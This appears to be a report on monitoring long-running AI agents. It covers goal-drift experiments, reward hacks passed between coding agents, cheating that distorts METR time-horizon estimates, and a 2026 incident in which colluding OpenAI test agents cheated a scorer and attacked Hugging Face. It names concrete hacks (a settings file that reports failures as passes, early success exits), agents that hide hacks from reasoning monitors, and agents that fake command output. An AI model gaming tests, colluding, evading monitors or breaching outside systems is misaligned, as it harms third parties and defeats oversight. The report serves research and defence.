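An agent that cheats in 2.5% of runs has about a 5% chance of completing 120 test runs without cheating, yet it would cheat about 25 times over 1,000 similar tasks. If every test run is clean, the 95% upper limit on the cheating rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs. A developer therefore needs about 300 clean runs to bring the limit down to 1%, and about 3,000 to bring it down to 0.1%.

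The limit is higher if the runs aren't independent. Each Claude model attempted only 20 tasks, six times each under different conditions. If an agent always behaves the same way on a given task, the experiment contains only 20 independent results, and the limit rises to about 14%. New tasks are therefore more informative than repeats of old ones.

Pooling results across models can hide the same problem. Seven models showed no cheating in 280 runs, which puts the upper limit on their average cheating rate at about 1.1%. But each model had only 40 of those runs, so the upper limit for any one model is about 7%.

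Comparing two conditions takes even more runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in cheating from 10% to 5%, a developer needs about 430 runs in each condition. This is affordable for small tasks. Ozer and Nti's 600 registered runs cost $14.23 in total.

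## Watching agents that run for hours or days

Most of Ozer and Nti's coding tasks were too short for an agent to forget its instructions or build an elaborate cheat. An agent that works for days has time to do both. It may drift from its goal through many small choices that each look reasonable, or persistently pursue a proxy for it.

### Losing the goal gradually

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured this gradual loss, or goal drift, by having language models manage a fund in a simulated stock market. They instructed the agent either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Stocks that served one goal worked against the other, so each purchase showed which goal the agent was following.

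In one test, the agent traded for 30 quarters while reading messages that favoured a goal other than its own. These included news articles praising the fund's competitors and emails in which staff and investors complained about the fund's direction, but no message included an instruction to change the agent's goal. Once the agent began to drift, it also read articles approving of its new strategy.

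The drift score was the share of the budget that the agent put into goal-aligned stocks in an undisturbed run, minus the share it put into them under pressure. A fall from 80% to 60% would score 0.2. When the prompt simply stated a profit goal, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93. With an emissions goal, they scored between 0.25 and 0.37. A stronger prompt, which told the agent to ignore everything except its assigned goal, reduced drift in every model. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting.

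In another test, the agent was told to pursue one goal temporarily as a step towards the other, then switch back. This shows whether a subgoal replaces the goal, as it did for the CoinRun agent. Agents drifted more after longer temporary phases. Some of this drift was inaction. For example, an agent could buy the right stocks but fail to sell the wrong ones it already held. Arike and colleagues also found that agents became more likely to repeat patterns in their own record as the record grew, which may explain part of the drift.

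### Taking over another agent's drift

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models. Their drift score at any step is

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (A − M)/T

where A is the money in stocks that serve the assigned goal, M is the money in stocks that serve the other goal, and T is the total. If an agent has 70 of 100 in goal-aligned stocks and 30 in the others, its score is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.3. A score of 0 means no drift and 1 means complete drift. Arike and colleagues' score adds up purchases over the whole run, but this one returns to zero if the agent corrects its holdings.

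Under pressure, every model except the older GPT-4o mini stayed at zero drift for 30 quarters, apart from small fluctuations. The researchers then had each model take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, and trade for ten more quarters. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had resisted the pressure in their own runs, generally drifted further. The versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason before acting usually identified the right goal but struggled to follow it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the right goal.

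GPT-5.1 was also the only model to recover every time after taking over from GPT-4o mini in the longer goal-switching test. The others put new money into profitable stocks but kept the low-emission ones GPT-4o mini had bought, even though their instructions were to use the whole budget. A coding agent might similarly write sound new code but leave an inherited workaround in place.

How well a model obeyed its developer poorly predicted how well it resisted drift. When a user message contradicted the developer's instructions, Qwen3-235B followed the developer more reliably than Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it was more prone to drift in several other tests.

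These results rest on ten runs per condition, and every takeover under pressure continued the same GPT-4o mini run. A high score can also reflect disagreement with the goal rather than forgetting. In a second simulation, agents had to put insured patients ahead of others in an emergency room while under pressure to treat the sickest first. A model that abandoned this goal might have remembered it but objected to it.

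### Long runs that stay on course

Long runs don't necessarily make agents drift. *3D GameDev Arena* (2026) tested agents that built browser games over several hours and about a thousand model calls. The agents scored between 96% and 100% for keeping to the goal over full runs, and at least 94% on the largest tasks. Any dips on those tasks came in the first quarter of the run rather than the last. Arike's and Menon's groups were trying to provoke drift, which may explain much of the difference in results.

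Agents did depart from their original plans. On large games, GPT-6.1 Sol's adherence to its plan fell from 100% to 91.4% in the last quarter, but its score for keeping to the goal stayed at 100%. Nearly all the unplanned work served the goal, typically because it had been approved after the agent wrote the plan. If the calendar user asks for time-zone support halfway through a repair, a monitor that checks only the first plan will wrongly report drift. The distinction isn't always this clear, and *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes that evaluators still have no standard way to separate acceptable adaptation from drift.

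An agent can also forget a rule while still pursuing its original goal. Long-running agents periodically replace their history with a summary to save space, which is called context compaction. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, warns that a summary designed to keep what the task needs may drop a safety rule that hasn't come up yet. For example, a summary made in the second hour could omit an instruction to leave the test files alone that only becomes relevant in the sixth.

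*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of drift. In commitment drift, the goal is missing from what the agent reads at later steps, so a program could help by restating it. In binding drift, the goal is still there, but the agent loses track of what the goal applies to. For example, the agent might intend to repair a date function but edit a similar function in another file. Restating the goal wouldn't fix that unless the reminder also named the right file.

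If people check only the finished work, they may not discover that an agent has drifted from its goal until it has wasted hours. Drift is hard to catch earlier because each action looks plausible on its own. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes using reinforcement learning to train a second agent that detects and corrects drift during the run. But if the second agent's training reward is flawed, it could steer the first agent toward a proxy instead of the intended goal.

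### Reward hacks that spread between agents

Agents can pick up reward hacks from one another's work, much as Menon's models picked up drift. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) first trained small open models on programming problems with tests that they could pass by cheating. One model learned mainly to add a settings file that reported failed tests as passes, and another to exit early with a success status. The researchers counted a submission as a hack only if it contained a known trick, passed the ordinary tests and failed a stricter check.

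They then showed other models three to ten passing submissions from these agents as examples, always from different problems. The table gives the share of new submissions that used the settings-file trick or another known hack after a model saw the first agent's work.

| Model | After 3 examples | After 10 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1% | 76.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5% | 84.9% |
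| Qwen3-235B | 9.2% | 40.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1% | 17.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 3.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.4% |

The early-exit trick generally spread less. Hu and colleagues suggest this is because a bare exit command looks unrelated to the problem, while a settings file looks like a reusable part of the test system. Most of the open models copied almost nothing, which may reflect a lack of skill as well as a refusal to cheat.

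GPT-5.5 resisted copying here, but its successor GPT-5.6 cheated in most of Ozer and Nti's coding runs. The models and tasks differ, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but a low cheating rate on one test may be a poor guide to the rate on another.

The researchers also removed the original cheating agent and let each new agent learn from the previous one's passing code. Across the full set of problems, honest solutions gradually diluted the hacks, but on problems that a model solved no more than half the time, the hacks persisted in several chains of agents. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the early-exit trick became more common, and the justifications accompanying it became more persuasive.

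A simplified calculation shows why difficulty matters. Suppose a small fraction x of the passing submissions are hacks and each agent sees k examples. It has about a kx chance of seeing a hack. If seeing one makes it cheat with probability θ, and it otherwise passes at a rate of u, the fraction of hacks in the next round is about

kxθ/u

so hacks multiply by kθ/u each round. With five examples and θ at 0.1, this factor is 0.63 when u is 0.8, and the hacks die out. When u is 0.2, the factor is 2.5 and they spread, because there are too few honest solutions to dilute them.

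Hu and colleagues found that an agent assigning work to others could encourage hacking to spread by favouring agents that hacked, even if it didn't hack itself. Code review reduced the number of hacks in the final work, but separate reviewing agents also rejected some genuine solutions. Reading the agents' reasoning could not replace checking their code, because the trained Qwen agents hid or disguised about 30% of their hacks in their reasoning, and the Llama and Gemma agents did so for nearly all of theirs.

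### How cheating distorts measures of long tasks

Shortcuts can also make an agent seem better at long tasks than it is. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that this isn't how long the model can keep running.

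METR's June 2026 estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended almost entirely on how it scored cheating:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the test's reliable range |

METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

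Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheats count as failures, 50% if the evaluator leaves them out and 70% if they count as successes. None of these figures shows how many of the four it could have solved honestly. When METR left out a real model's cheating attempts, it also lost all its data for several of its most informative long tasks. METR therefore doesn't consider any of its three estimates a robust measure of that model's ability.

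### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during an internal test of their hacking ability. The test, ExploitGym, asks an agent to exploit a particular weakness in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. Some were impossible to solve by the required method.

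OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but the agents found a way to exchange messages. Within hours, they worked out how to produce the flags without completing the tasks. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, explains why they kept going after that. The agents had read a paper about ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained each flag. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags and passed.

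The agents spent days looking for ways to make their cheating look legitimate. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this search. METR used AI agents to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Of these, 97 wanted access to the scorer or information about it, 89 wanted solutions or records of other attempts, and 66 wanted shared computing resources or login details. Many had more than one motive. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications carefully.

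About 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 joined the attack. Some had budgets large enough to run for many days. Activity fell sharply early on 12 July, when a large group of agents stopped at the same moment. METR thinks an outside process probably ended their runs, so the drop isn't evidence that they gave up.

### Impatience or capture?

The agents were patient. They could have submitted a flag at once but kept working for days without any improvement in their scores. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. One agent with a large remaining budget hesitated, then ended its run after others urged it to, reasoning "Sacrifice rational". It thought its own chance of success might already be near zero, so it may not have thought it was giving up much.

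This was capture, because the agents planned, divided the work and persisted in order to satisfy a scorer instead of demonstrating the skill the test was meant to measure. They were also wrong about what the scorer required. Correcting that belief would have ended the extra work, but would also have encouraged them to submit the flags they had got by cheating.

Some agents drifted further and stopped working even towards their own scores. One wrote, "Task originally exploit challenge; we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary". Another paused because it recognised the attack was outside its task, then continued when a fellow agent told it to go ahead. A few refused to take part, but more than 90% of the 533 agents that METR tracked before and during the attack joined it.

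In its technical report, OpenAI traces part of this behaviour to training. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it gained access to it, copied it and received a reward. During one of the main model's training runs, agents tried more often to probe beyond their permitted environment. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to use the message board when they had harder tasks or more room to reason. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board.

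The agents may have cheated partly because they had no honest way to finish, as in Zhong and colleagues' impossible coding tasks. OpenAI plans to reward agents for reporting broken tasks or stopping safely, and to train them to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. In preliminary tests, adding the instructions and software used in its public products cut the agents' tendency to attack outside systems more than 100-fold.

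The explanation of why the agents acted as they did is still incomplete. The outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of the records, although agents running the same model had taken part in the attack. The investigators didn't examine how the behaviour arose in training.

### What to log

OpenAI says that its system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but it wasn't running on these tests. Staff had also noticed message-board activity in late May. A log is therefore useful only if someone reads the alerts and can stop a run. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

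The log should be stored where the agent can't change it. METR found that agents had faked the output of some commands in about 7% of the transcripts, although these cases were small experiments.

| Sign to log | What it could indicate | An innocent explanation to check |
|---|---|---|
| A smaller share of the work serves the assigned goal | Goal drift | The user approved a change |
| New work serves the goal, but earlier mistakes remain | Drift through inaction | The agent has scheduled the corrections for later |
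| The latest summary omits the goal or a rule | Commitment drift, or a rule the agent may soon break | A program supplies the missing instruction at each step |
| The agent states the right goal but edits the wrong file | Binding drift | The bug has a second cause in that file |
| The agent keeps working after it has a passing answer | Pursuit of a real or imagined scoring rule | It is checking cases that the tests miss |
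| The agent looks for hidden tests or details of the scorer | Preparation for reward hacking | The task includes repairing the tests |
| Effort rises while progress stops | An impossible task, with a growing risk of shortcuts | The task is difficult but solvable |
| Another agent supplies a new goal or permission | A goal taken over from a peer | The developer gave that agent authority |
| The same unusual code appears in several agents' work | A reward hack spreading between them | They used the same approved template |
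| The agent takes a quick workaround when an honest repair would earn more | Impatience | The user needs a temporary fix immediately |
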